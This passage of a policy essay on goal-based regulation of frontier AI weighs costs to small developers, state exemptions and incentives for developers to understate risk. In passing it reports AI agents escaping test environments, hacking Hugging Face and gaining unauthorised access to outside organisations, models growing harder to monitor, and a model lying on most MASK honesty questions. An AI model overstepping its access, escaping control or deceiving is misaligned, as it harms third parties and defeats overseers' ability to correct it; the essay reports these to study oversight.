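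The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the office's earlier supervision as very cooperative. In the new requests, the office assumed that developers had already prepared their documents and either signed the code or found another way to comply. It asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about assessing and reducing that risk.

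The AI Office had two specific incidents to investigate that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient. The office's formal requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

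In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and how each company had changed its risk assessment in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If they are, the margins in older assessments may be too small, because developers would be less likely to notice a dangerous ability or a failed safeguard.

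Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers that stage, because it exempts research. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company never releases may still be covered. The code treats risk assessment as continuous, including during development, but requires a full assessment only before a model goes on the market or when an earlier justification is in doubt. The incidents suggest that this may be too little assessment for a model that can attack other companies while its developer is still testing it.

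The European Commission has published little about how much assessment is enough. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) uses the principle of proportionality to interpret the part of the code on who manages risk within a company. It provides a detailed checklist for assigning those responsibilities, but there is no similar checklist for deciding how deep an evaluation should go. Uuk reports on an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

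By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A decision on that point would be developers' first real indication of how much assurance work the Commission expects before a model's release.

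## Whether small developers and low-risk releases benefit

Supporters of goal-based regulation say it reduces the burden on small developers and low-risk releases, but a small firm's model isn't always low-risk. If assurance effort follows model risk, a large laboratory should do less work for a harmless release, while a start-up that has distilled a dangerous ability from another company's model should get no reduction. A small firm with a harmless model should also do less, but how much less depends on the minimum work any firm needs to do to write a safety case and defend it to a regulator.

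### The supporters' own case for rules

Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases for the highest-risk systems, but they think rules are often cheaper for developers to comply with and give them more legal certainty. The main exception is a badly written rule that creates unnecessary work.

The extra cost of a safety case can be divided into documentation and risk management. Documentation costs come from keeping records and turning them into an explicit argument. Risk management costs come from raising a firm's testing and safeguards to the standard that a safety case presupposes, so only developers below that standard bear them. A leading laboratory with its own red-teamers would mostly pay for documentation, but a start-up would probably pay for both.

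Legal uncertainty can also be expensive for a small firm. Suppose a start-up earns all its $5 million annual revenue from one model, and the regulator has a 10% chance of rejecting its safety case and keeping the model off the market for six months. A rejection would cost the start-up $2.5 million in revenue, so the expected loss is $250,000. A laboratory with 20 products faces the same chance of rejection for each one, but a single delay wouldn't threaten its survival.

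Buhl and colleagues list the conditions under which safety cases are preferable to rules, and conclude that conditions in the frontier AI industry favour safety cases. The right-hand column below shows how some of these conditions apply to a small firm whose model is well behind the frontier.

| Condition | Frontier laboratory | Small firm well behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Experts can't yet specify good rules | Likely | Less likely, since others have studied similar models |
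| The developer knows much more than the regulator | Likely | Doubtful, especially about dangerous abilities |
| The risk is high | Possible | Usually not |
| Few developers are covered | Likely | No |
| Developers can absorb the costs | Likely | Often not |

Nearly all the reasons for choosing safety cases are therefore weaker for small firms. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their argument for starting with principles. They assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, and accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if they can't. The assumption probably holds for a company with a large legal department, but not for a start-up without a lawyer.

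Both papers are about frontier developers, so this isn't a contradiction. But the supporters' best arguments for goal-based regulation therefore don't show that it helps small firms.

### Small firms under British health and safety law

British workplace safety law has been largely goal-based since the 1970s, so it offers some evidence of how small firms cope with such rules. Decker draws on a 2011 review of that law by the risk management specialist Ragnar Löfstedt. Employers overwhelmingly supported the duty to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", because it let them manage risks in proportion. But many were confused about what would satisfy the duty. Small firms, which seldom have an in-house safety expert, found it especially hard to interpret and were liable to do too much or too little.

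Löfstedt also heard complaints that the system drove small firms to consultants, some of whose advice went beyond the law and did little to improve safety. Some businesses wrote or bought long documents covering every conceivable risk, which sometimes distracted them from controlling the serious ones. According to estimates in the review, small firms spent almost six times as much per employee on risk assessments as large organisations did.

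A gap of that size would arise if most of the work were the same for every firm. Suppose an assessment costs £1,900 plus £20 per employee. A firm with 19 employees pays £120 per employee and a firm with 1,900 pays £21, so the small firm pays 5.7 times as much per employee.

The sixfold figure is for ordinary workplaces, so it is weak evidence of what an AI safety case costs. It also doesn't show that rules would have been cheaper for the small firms, since rules have fixed costs too. Decker warns that the merits of a goal-based regime depend on what the alternative would have achieved, and that few researchers have compared the two systematically. He also reports an argument that rules can favour the rich, because a firm with good lawyers can get around them while a firm without lawyers bears the full burden.

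Confusion about how much assurance is enough is a bigger problem for the proportionality claim than cost. A law that permits a ten-page safety case for a harmless model helps only a firm that knows ten pages will be enough. A start-up that doesn't know this might pay a consultant for 200 pages, and the consultant has little reason to recommend fewer. In Britain, some small firms asked for more prescriptive rules for much the same reason.

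Decker reports that this problem may diminish as an industry gains and shares experience. British employers have had decades to do that with ladders and machine guards, but AI developers have had far less time, and their models keep changing.

*Regulations can burden small businesses*, an article in The Conversation, reviews research and concludes that some "red tape" can even be good for small firms. A safety case might help an unknown company by persuading a hospital or a bank to buy from it. Buhl and colleagues note that firms in other industries use safety cases to build trust with customers and governments. But companies benefit in this way only if customers can tell a good safety case from a bad one.

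### The minimum cost of a safety case

Suppose that writing and defending a safety case costs at least $400,000, however harmless the model, and $10 million for a dangerous one. These invented figures show how a fixed cost affects firms of different sizes. The table gives the cost as a share of annual revenue.

| Developer | Harmless model | Dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $5 million in revenue | 8% | 200% |
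| Laboratory with $5 billion in revenue | 0.008% | 0.2% |

Whether the start-up with a harmless model benefits from goal-based regulation depends on the alternative. If every model needed a $10 million assessment, the start-up could not release anything, and proportionality would save it $9.6 million. If the alternative were a short list of prescribed tests costing $50,000 (1% of its revenue), goal-based regulation would cost it $350,000 more.

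A start-up with a dangerous model can't afford the assurance work. A risk-based policy should have this effect, because a developer's small size doesn't make its model safer.

The laboratory can also spread the cost of a safety case over many releases. Suppose it releases 20 harmless models a year and can reuse most of its first safety case, so that the first costs $400,000 and each of the others $100,000. It pays $2.3 million, or $115,000 per model. The start-up releases one model and pays $400,000, about three and a half times as much per model. The EU code's relief for models that resemble an accepted reference model could give developers with many releases this advantage.

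Regulators could increase this advantage by accident. Decker describes how a goal-based regime gives them the flexibility to reward firms with good compliance records, for instance by supervising them less closely. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but a new firm has no record to reward. He also notes a concern that larger firms would gain most from such treatment because they can spread the cost of good compliance over more business.

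### Low-risk releases and recurring cases

Low-risk releases tend to be numerous and similar to one another, and rules usually cost less than goals for conduct of that kind. Decker sets out the economic argument, which comes largely from the legal scholar Louis Kaplow. Whoever writes a rule has to work out in advance what firms should do, but does so only once. Under a goal, firms and regulators work it out afresh each time, which costs more overall unless the conduct is rare or varied.

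Suppose a regulator spends $5 million writing a testing rule for models that draft text and do little else. Developers can then comply for $50,000 per release instead of writing a $400,000 safety case. The rule saves them $350,000 per release, so it pays for itself by the fifteenth release. If the rule also saves the regulator a $50,000 review of each safety case, and checking compliance costs almost nothing, the rule pays for itself by the thirteenth.

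A rule that became obsolete every year would need 13 to 15 such releases a year to be worthwhile. That seems easy to reach for ordinary models, because developers release so many of them. It would be much harder for frontier models, which may have only a handful of releases a year, each of which could raise a problem that the rule's writers hadn't considered.

Low-risk releases benefit from proportionality if the alternative is a full safety case. But their developers might save more effort if the regulator replaced the safety case with a rule, and they would know in advance what they had to do. The saving would disappear if a developer had to write most of a safety case to show that its model qualified for the rule.

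Buhl and colleagues propose a way to develop such rules. Regulators would require safety cases for the newest systems, learn from them which practices work, and turn those practices into precise rules that replace safety cases for later systems of similar capability. Regulators would repeat this process as the frontier advanced. Buhl and colleagues add that a regulator could start collecting safety cases for this purpose before it had any power to block a release.

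Small developers could benefit from this arrangement. Suppose a leading laboratory has to meet a regulatory goal, and spends $10 million working out how to test a model's ability to find software flaws. Two years later the regulator makes that test a rule, and by then it costs $100,000 to run. A start-up that has caught up with the laboratory's earlier models can follow the rule without repeating the research.

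Requiring other developers to copy leading laboratories' practices carries some risks. A leading laboratory may have relied on a staff of 50 red-teamers or on private data about its users, and a rule that required either would shut out start-ups. Practices that suit a closed service may not suit a model with public weights. A rule for models of similar overall capability could also miss a specific dangerous ability. The regulator would have to work out why a practice made the laboratory's model safe before prescribing it to anyone else.

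### Guidance, templates and shared tests

A regulator can set a goal and still give small firms most of the certainty of a rule. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) does this with Approved Codes of Practice, of which there were 53 in 2011. Employers don't have to follow a code, but if HSE prosecutes an employer who ignored the relevant part of one, a court can find the employer at fault unless the employer shows that it complied with the law in some other way. HSE also publishes ordinary guidance, and says that following it is normally enough to comply with the law.

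Decker explains that combining goals with guidance or safe harbours (conduct the regulator has agreed in advance to accept) lets firms look for a better method if they want to, while firms that find this too costly or uncertain can follow the guidance. An AI regulator might announce, for example, that it would normally accept a model that does clearly worse than certain public models on a published set of tests. A developer with a harmless model would then know which tests to run and when it had done enough.

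The usual objection to guidance is that firms start to treat it as binding, so nobody uses the flexibility that justified setting a goal. That would be a serious loss at the frontier, where regulators want laboratories to invent better assurance methods. It matters less for a start-up whose product drafts letters and that doesn't want to invent its own methods. Too much guidance is a bigger danger for the start-up, which could have to read hundreds of pages to find the few that apply.

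Other remedies reduce the fixed cost directly. Buhl and colleagues suggest templates and industry standards to cut documentation costs. Developers could also share the cost of building tests, and governments could supply computing power. To see how much these measures might help, suppose the $400,000 minimum breaks down as follows.

| Item | Cost alone | Cost with help | Form of help |
|---|---|---|---|
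| Writing the safety case | $150,000 | $75,000 | A template halves the work |
| Building the tests | $150,000 | $15,000 | Ten firms share them |
| Computing to run the tests | $50,000 | $0 | A public cluster provides it |
| Answering the regulator | $50,000 | $50,000 | None |
| Total | $400,000 | $140,000 | |

The total falls from 8% of the start-up's revenue to 2.8%. On these figures, sharing the tests saves more than the template and the public computing combined. The template is still the easiest of the three to provide, because someone only has to write it once, but a firm that fills it in without understanding it may produce an argument that doesn't fit the model.

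Some public support for small developers exists or is planned. The EU code lets small firms ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 sets up a consortium to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. But testing also requires someone who can competently elicit the model's abilities, and a start-up may not have such a person. If government evaluators ran the tests for small firms, they would solve that problem too, but they would need enough staff to avoid delaying releases.

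These measures make the same evidence cheaper to produce without treating a small firm's model as safer than it is. Even a start-up with a dangerous model could therefore use them without lowering the standard.

### Exemptions in three state laws

US states have mostly taken a blunter approach, exempting smaller firms from the heaviest duties. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all concern frontier developers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, compares the three and argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The laws are only partly goal-based, because they require developers to publish their plans and report what goes wrong, but not to prove that each model is below a set level of risk.

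Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to the California Assembly analysis, any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. Its employees also have whistleblower protection. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, the main additional duty of large developers is to publish annual safety frameworks that cover how they govern themselves, how they identify, assess and reduce major risks, and how their methods compare with recognised standards.

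New York's law uses the same revenue threshold. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers above it will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 goes further. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

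| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | All frontier developers | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent; whistleblower protection | January 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | The duties above, and an annual safety framework | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
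| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large frontier developers | Safety framework; incident reports; annual independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

A company's duties increase sharply when its revenue crosses the threshold. Suppose the framework, the staff to maintain it and an annual audit cost $3 million a year. A developer that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue takes on that full cost after adding only $2 million in sales. If it keeps 20% of each extra dollar as profit, it needs $15 million in extra sales to cover the cost, so it would make slightly less profit at any revenue between the threshold and $514 million than at $499 million.

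Firms near the threshold have only a weak reason to delay some sales. The $3 million cost is only 0.6% of a company's revenue if it takes in $500 million, and few fast-growing companies would give up much growth to avoid it. Legislators could also phase in the duties over two or three years to make the increase more gradual.

The jump in what outsiders know seems more important. A company just above the threshold must publish a framework for how it assesses catastrophic risk, while a company just below it with an identical model need not. In California, the state might first learn of a problem at the smaller company from an incident report. This difference in disclosure doesn't correspond to a difference in risk between the two companies.

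### Revenue as a guide to danger

There is a good argument for exempting small firms. An exemption removes the fixed cost, whereas proportionality only reduces the work above the minimum. If the exemption is based on revenue, a firm can tell from its accounts whether it qualifies, without a consultant or a test. An exemption also lets regulators concentrate their staff on the few companies most likely to build the most capable models. Competition from start-ups may be worth protecting too, particularly if heavy duties would leave the market to large companies.

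The revenue threshold in these laws does less to help small developers than it appears to, because the compute threshold already exempts most start-ups. Few small companies could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations. Most companies that exceed the compute threshold but have less than $500 million in revenue are small only in the sense that they haven't sold much yet, since they have enough money to train a frontier model.

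A developer's revenue has little to do with how much harm its model could do. If small developers were defined by revenue, a company that had raised several billion dollars and sold nothing would count as one, even if it had trained a model as capable as any on the market and used it only for its own research. If it published the model's weights free of charge, the risk might be higher than with a paid service, but its revenue would still be zero.

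A start-up that distills a dangerous ability into a small model could fall below both cut-offs. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment on putting laws like SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list which companies to cover among the choices California must make early on. They expect these choices to shape how the state manages AI risk for years, and note that SB 53 has already inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. Other states could therefore copy a poorly chosen cut-off.

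The risk from exempting small firms depends on how many dangerous models they release. Suppose ten large firms and 90 small ones each release a model, and four of the large firms' models and two of the small firms' models are dangerous. Exempting the small firms saves them at least $400,000 each, or $36 million in total, but leaves two of the six dangerous models without a safety case. If assessment would have prevented the harm from both, a saving of $36 million makes the exemption worthwhile only if the expected harm from each unassessed dangerous model is less than $18 million.

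A screening test for the exempt firms would be better value. At $20,000 each, testing all 90 would cost them $1.8 million. If the test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, about 11 firms would then need a safety case, which adds $4.2 million at the minimum price. The firms would pay about $6 million in total, instead of $36 million for 90 safety cases, and on average 1.8 of the two dangerous models would get a proper assessment.

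Under this scheme, most small firms with $5 million in revenue would pay 0.4% of it, compared with 8% if every firm had to write a safety case. Firms would pay more because something about their models looked worrying, regardless of the firm's size. But the scheme works only if the screening test is good at finding dangerous abilities in the unusual models that small firms might build, which are the models evaluators have studied least.

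### California's proposed standards for all developers

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November announcement from the governor's office, sets out recommendations that would move California away from exemptions. They come from a state agency that consulted four outside experts. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". Companies would also have to undergo independent safety testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment.

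The recommendations also cover emergencies. Companies would report more incidents and prepare verified ways to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. Two recently signed California laws would support the testing by creating a framework for independent verifiers and a public register of AI auditors.

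These are only recommendations. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), from Newsroom America, reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January.

Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as letting frontier companies design their own risk management while giving the government power to verify their claims. The new proposal would change the number of firms covered and also have the state set the minimum itself. Schuett and colleagues recommend moving towards rules as regulators learn more, and the proposal is a step in that direction, though it comes less than a year after SB 53 took effect.

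The effect on small developers depends largely on what the announcement means by "all", which it doesn't define. Elsewhere it refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models", which suggests that some duties might apply only to those. If "all" means every frontier developer, the main effect would be to remove the advantage of well-funded companies with little revenue. If it includes anyone who trains a model, the letter-drafting start-up would also be covered.

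The broad reading would close the gap that lets a small firm release a dangerous model unassessed, but it could also bring back the fixed cost that the exemptions removed. If independent verification cost $100,000 at each of the three stages, the start-up would pay $300,000, or 6% of its revenue, even if its model were harmless. Developers that publish their weights would have difficulty meeting shutdown duties, because they cannot switch off copies on other people's computers.

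California could avoid most of this burden by making the baseline a short set of published tests and requiring independent verification only when those tests don't clearly show that a model lacks dangerous abilities. A harmless model, such as one that drafts letters, would then need little assurance work, whether it came from a large laboratory or a start-up.

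## Whether proportionality leads developers to do too little

A developer can safely do little assurance work on a letter-drafting model only if the model is harmless, and under goal-based regulation the developer is usually the first to judge whether it is. The developer also pays for the assessment and loses sales if the assessment delays a release. The claim that assurance effort will be proportionate to risk therefore fails if developers who choose the depth of their own safety cases tend to make them too shallow.

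### A firm that bears only part of the harm

Economists expect a firm to take too few precautions when other people bear most of the harm. Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives two reasons why the threat of a lawsuit may not correct this. The firm may have too little money to pay for the harm, and the victims may never sue, for instance because they can't show who caused it. Shavell sees both as reasons to regulate safety in advance. But he also thinks firms often know their own risks better than a regulator does, which is a reason to let them choose their precautions and make them pay for any harm afterwards. Goal-based regulation is partly an attempt to combine regulation in advance with firms' knowledge of their own risks.

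A hypothetical case shows how large the shortfall could be. Suppose an AI model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. Its developer can spend *e* million dollars on testing the model and acting on the results, which multiplies the chance of harm by exp(−*e*/5). Each extra $5 million then removes about 63% of the remaining risk. The expected harm starts at $100 million, so the total cost to society, in millions of dollars, is

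*e* + 100 exp(−*e*/5).

Another million dollars is worth spending as long as it prevents more than a million dollars of expected harm. The amount it prevents is about 20 exp(−*e*/5) million dollars, which falls to one million when *e* = 5 ln(20), or about $15 million. It is best for society to stop there, with $5 million of expected harm remaining.

A developer that bears only a share *s* of the harm stops spending earlier, when 20*s* exp(−*e*/5) = 1. It spends 5 ln(20*s*) million dollars, or nothing if *s* is 5% or less. A company with $1 billion in assets can pay at most a tenth of the $10 billion in harm, so it would spend about $3.5 million (5 ln 2). If there were also only a 40% chance that anyone could prove in court that its model caused the harm, the company would expect to bear 4% of the harm and would spend nothing.

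| Share of harm the developer bears | Developer's spending | Expected harm remaining | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $15.0 million | $5 million | $20.0 million |
| 50% | $11.5 million | $10 million | $21.5 million |
| 10% | $3.5 million | $50 million | $53.5 million |
| 4% | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |

If a developer bears half the harm, its choice costs society only $1.5 million more than the best possible choice, but the extra cost rises to $33.5 million if it bears a tenth. So developers' incentives don't have to match the public interest closely, but a developer that expects to bear only a few percent of the harm may do nothing.

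### What grading adds

This shortfall would exist even without proportionality, and a regulator who knew the model's risk could correct it by requiring $15 million of effort. But proportionality ties the required effort to that risk, and the regulator usually gets its estimate of the risk from the developer.

Suppose the regulator requires whatever effort would be best for society if the developer's estimate were right. If the developer reports an *r*% chance of harm, it must spend 5 ln(20*r*) million dollars. A developer that honestly reports 1% must spend $15 million. If it reports 0.1% instead, it must spend only $3.5 million, which is what a developer that bears a tenth of the harm would have spent without regulation. Understating the risk tenfold has the same effect on the formula as bearing a tenth of the harm, so a developer that can report any figure can avoid spending more than it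 would have without regulation.

The false report saves this developer $11.5 million and adds $45 million of expected harm, of which the developer bears $4.5 million. The developer gains $7 million overall, so only an expected penalty above $7 million would deter it. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*), so a single fine wouldn't be enough even if the state were certain to impose it.

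Honest mistakes also matter, because underestimating the risk does more damage than overestimating it. A developer that overestimates the risk tenfold spends $26.5 million, which costs society $7 million more than the best choice would. One that underestimates it tenfold costs society $33.5 million more than the best choice would. Even if developers made both mistakes equally often, the underestimates would do nearly five times as much damage.

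Developers also have a reason to avoid testing, because it may reveal a danger that puts the model in a higher grade and obliges them to spend more. This temptation is strongest just below a grade with very expensive duties, and AI developers face such a steep rise in costs when an inability argument fails.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, committed the company to pause if a model reached a new level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that, by the company's own account, this commitment gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached the next level. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's revision, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities (quoted by Gallagher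 in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*), though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Karnofsky was defending the removal of the commitment, so he had a reason to stress its bad effects, but companies rarely admit that their own safety policies gave them a motive to understate risk.

### Weak tests and late reports

A developer can reach a low risk estimate without falsifying anything. The easiest way is probably to under-elicit the model's capabilities in testing, because an inability argument treats poor test results as evidence of safety.

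How evaluators score refusals can change a model's risk grade. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports a test of hard-to-find laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. An earlier model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, refused to answer, or gave only a safe partial answer, on 30% of the test. An evaluator who counted these responses as failures could underestimate what the model knows. OpenAI counts them as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a model answered half the questions correctly and refused another 30%, it would score 50% with refusals counted as failures and 80% by OpenAI's method. With a threshold of 60%, the two methods would put the model in different grades.

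METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 companies' policies and finds commitments to full elicitation in seven (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon). It finds no such commitment in the policies of xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic and Naver. The comparison covers only the policy documents, so it doesn't show how thoroughly each company tests in practice.

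Criddle (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with several months previously. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had made the process faster, and that it was confident in its methods. Both accounts could be true, because automation can run a known test in an hour but probably helps less with finding a danger that nobody has thought to test for.

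Some safety documents also came late. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a public safety report (Fortune, 2025), although it had joined a 2024 pledge to be open about its risk assessments. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. The delay doesn't prove that the tests were late or thin, but nobody outside the company could check what it had done during those weeks.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, graded eight developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December. Anthropic and OpenAI did best with a C+, Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and the five lowest-ranked companies had major gaps in their risk assessment disclosures. By July 2026 several developers had published fuller frameworks, but *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits,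 though it credited Anthropic with strong elicitation. The grades are consistent with the view that some developers do too little, but they depend heavily on what each company publishes, so an index can't easily distinguish a firm that tests little from one that tests a lot without disclosing it.

Developers have some control even over outside tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that when outsiders assess a model using confidential information, the developer can substantially influence the timing and scope of the work and whether it is published.

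### Limits, updates and comparisons with rivals

A developer can also try to stay just under a limit. Under SB 53, for example, a company that stopped training at 9 × 10^25 operations would fall below the compute cut-off and probably lose little capability. It would be hard to prove that the company stopped there to avoid the cut-off, because it may have ordinary commercial reasons for training a slightly smaller model.

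xAI's experience with a limit of its own is better documented. In August 2025 the company published a framework with a limit on dishonesty. It would release a model only if it lied on fewer than half the questions in MASK, a set of tests that put pressure on a model to contradict what it otherwise states as its belief. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied on 71.9% of them.

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports this figure openly and defends the release with what amounts to an argument from proportionality. The model was for coding, xAI didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, and it was weaker than Grok 4 in every category of dangerous capability that the company measured. But *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), a post by the watchdog AI Lab Watch, points out that the limit had no exception for less capable models or particular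 uses. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, likewise reported the release as a breach. Gallagher argues that a coding agent may pose a greater risk of escaping control than a chatbot does, because it acts and doesn't merely talk. If so, xAI applied proportionality in the wrong direction.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) reports that the more deliberate version of Grok 4.1 lied on 49% of the questions, up from 43% for Grok 4. With about 1,000 questions, chance could move the score by three percentage points either way, so the true rate may not have been below the limit. The score also doesn't show that xAI aimed for 49%. The company says it trained the model to be more honest and that this reduced lying.

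Developers can also do too little when they update a model. If a policy requires new tests after a 20% gain in capability, a developer could release four updates of 15% each and gain 75% in total without running them. A developer can also rely on an old assessment after a large improvement. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode that lets its Gemini 3 model reason for longer. Gallagher reports that the updated mode scored 84.6% on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises a new evaluation when an update materially improves performance.

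When asked about this, Google said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later said it had run further safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which is plausible but unproven. The scores suggest that a developer can describe a system as the same model after its abilities have changed a great deal.

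Finally, a developer can justify doing less by pointing to its rivals. A footnote in Anthropic's old policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund think that relying on this clause would have encouraged the company to argue that a release added little risk even when that wasn't true. If every developer reasoned this way, each could cite the others to justify weaker safeguards, and standards would fall to those of the least careful developer.

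An appendix to Anthropic's revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties some commitments to what competitors do. The company now starts with weaker commitments for future models and adopts stronger ones if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a significant effort to match any competitor that has more effective safeguards at similar cost, so comparison can raise standards as well as lower them. If Anthropic justifies a decision partly by how little risk the decision adds, its board and a separate trust must approve the report. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the revision but came to see it more positively, partly because they prefer an honest policy to commitments that nobody will keep.

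### Two disputes under SB 53

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write. The two main disputes over this requirement in 2026 concern OpenAI. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that Gallagher writes for, raised both.

In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that it treated as having "High" cyber capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out because the model passed all three of the company's warning tests. The margin may have been small. On one of the tests, which measures how consistently a model can exploit flaws in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and its predecessor 87%. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, that is a difference of about three successes.

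The dispute is about what the High rating required. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, which the company lacked. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one couldn't. But OpenAI admitted in the model's system card that it had no robust test for that ability and had to rely on proxies. A lawyer at Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

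OpenAI therefore rated the model cautiously but took a narrow view of what followed from the rating. That view rests on an inability argument, that the model lacks long-range autonomy, and the tests behind the argument have acknowledged weaknesses. The view might still be correct. But if a regulator had asked OpenAI to choose the depth of assurance by its own estimate of risk, OpenAI would have based its choice on an inadequately tested claim about the model's autonomy.

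The second dispute began in September. Nolan and Forlini report that in May OpenAI had published a new framework, written for the law, in which it promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing their tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53 and that its older framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had given Astra the highest cyber rating under that older framework, so it was not hiding the model's abilities. But the older framework doesn't cover loss of control, and OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment in July.

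Together, the two disputes suggest that a law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less, though neither proves that OpenAI did too little testing. Gallagher argues that Anthropic has already responded by promising less. Just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate framework for legal purposes that defined risk tiers but attached no binding safeguards to them, and it left its more detailed commitments in its voluntary policy. An inspector checking Anthropic against the legal framework would probably find that it complied.

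### The Nimrod safety case

People can also do too little because they already believe a system is safe. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

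*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of an independent inquiry, found that the safety case had missed the design flaws that probably caused the fire. It attributed this mainly to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the people writing the safety case treated it as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but the ministry's team and QinetiQ accepted the work.

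Proportionality might have made this worse. If the ministry had first asked how risky the Nimrod was, it would probably have concluded from the same 30 years that the risk was low, and everyone would have had a principled reason to look less hard. An AI developer whose last ten models caused no disaster could easily reason the same way about the eleventh.

But Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them succinct, proportionate and light on documents, with the people who operate the equipment doing more of the work themselves. The Nimrod safety case was long, but nobody had seriously tried to find out how the aircraft might catch fire. His recommendations are compatible with writing less about every system, but they don't support investigating a system less because its owner expects to find nothing.

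### Evidence of caution
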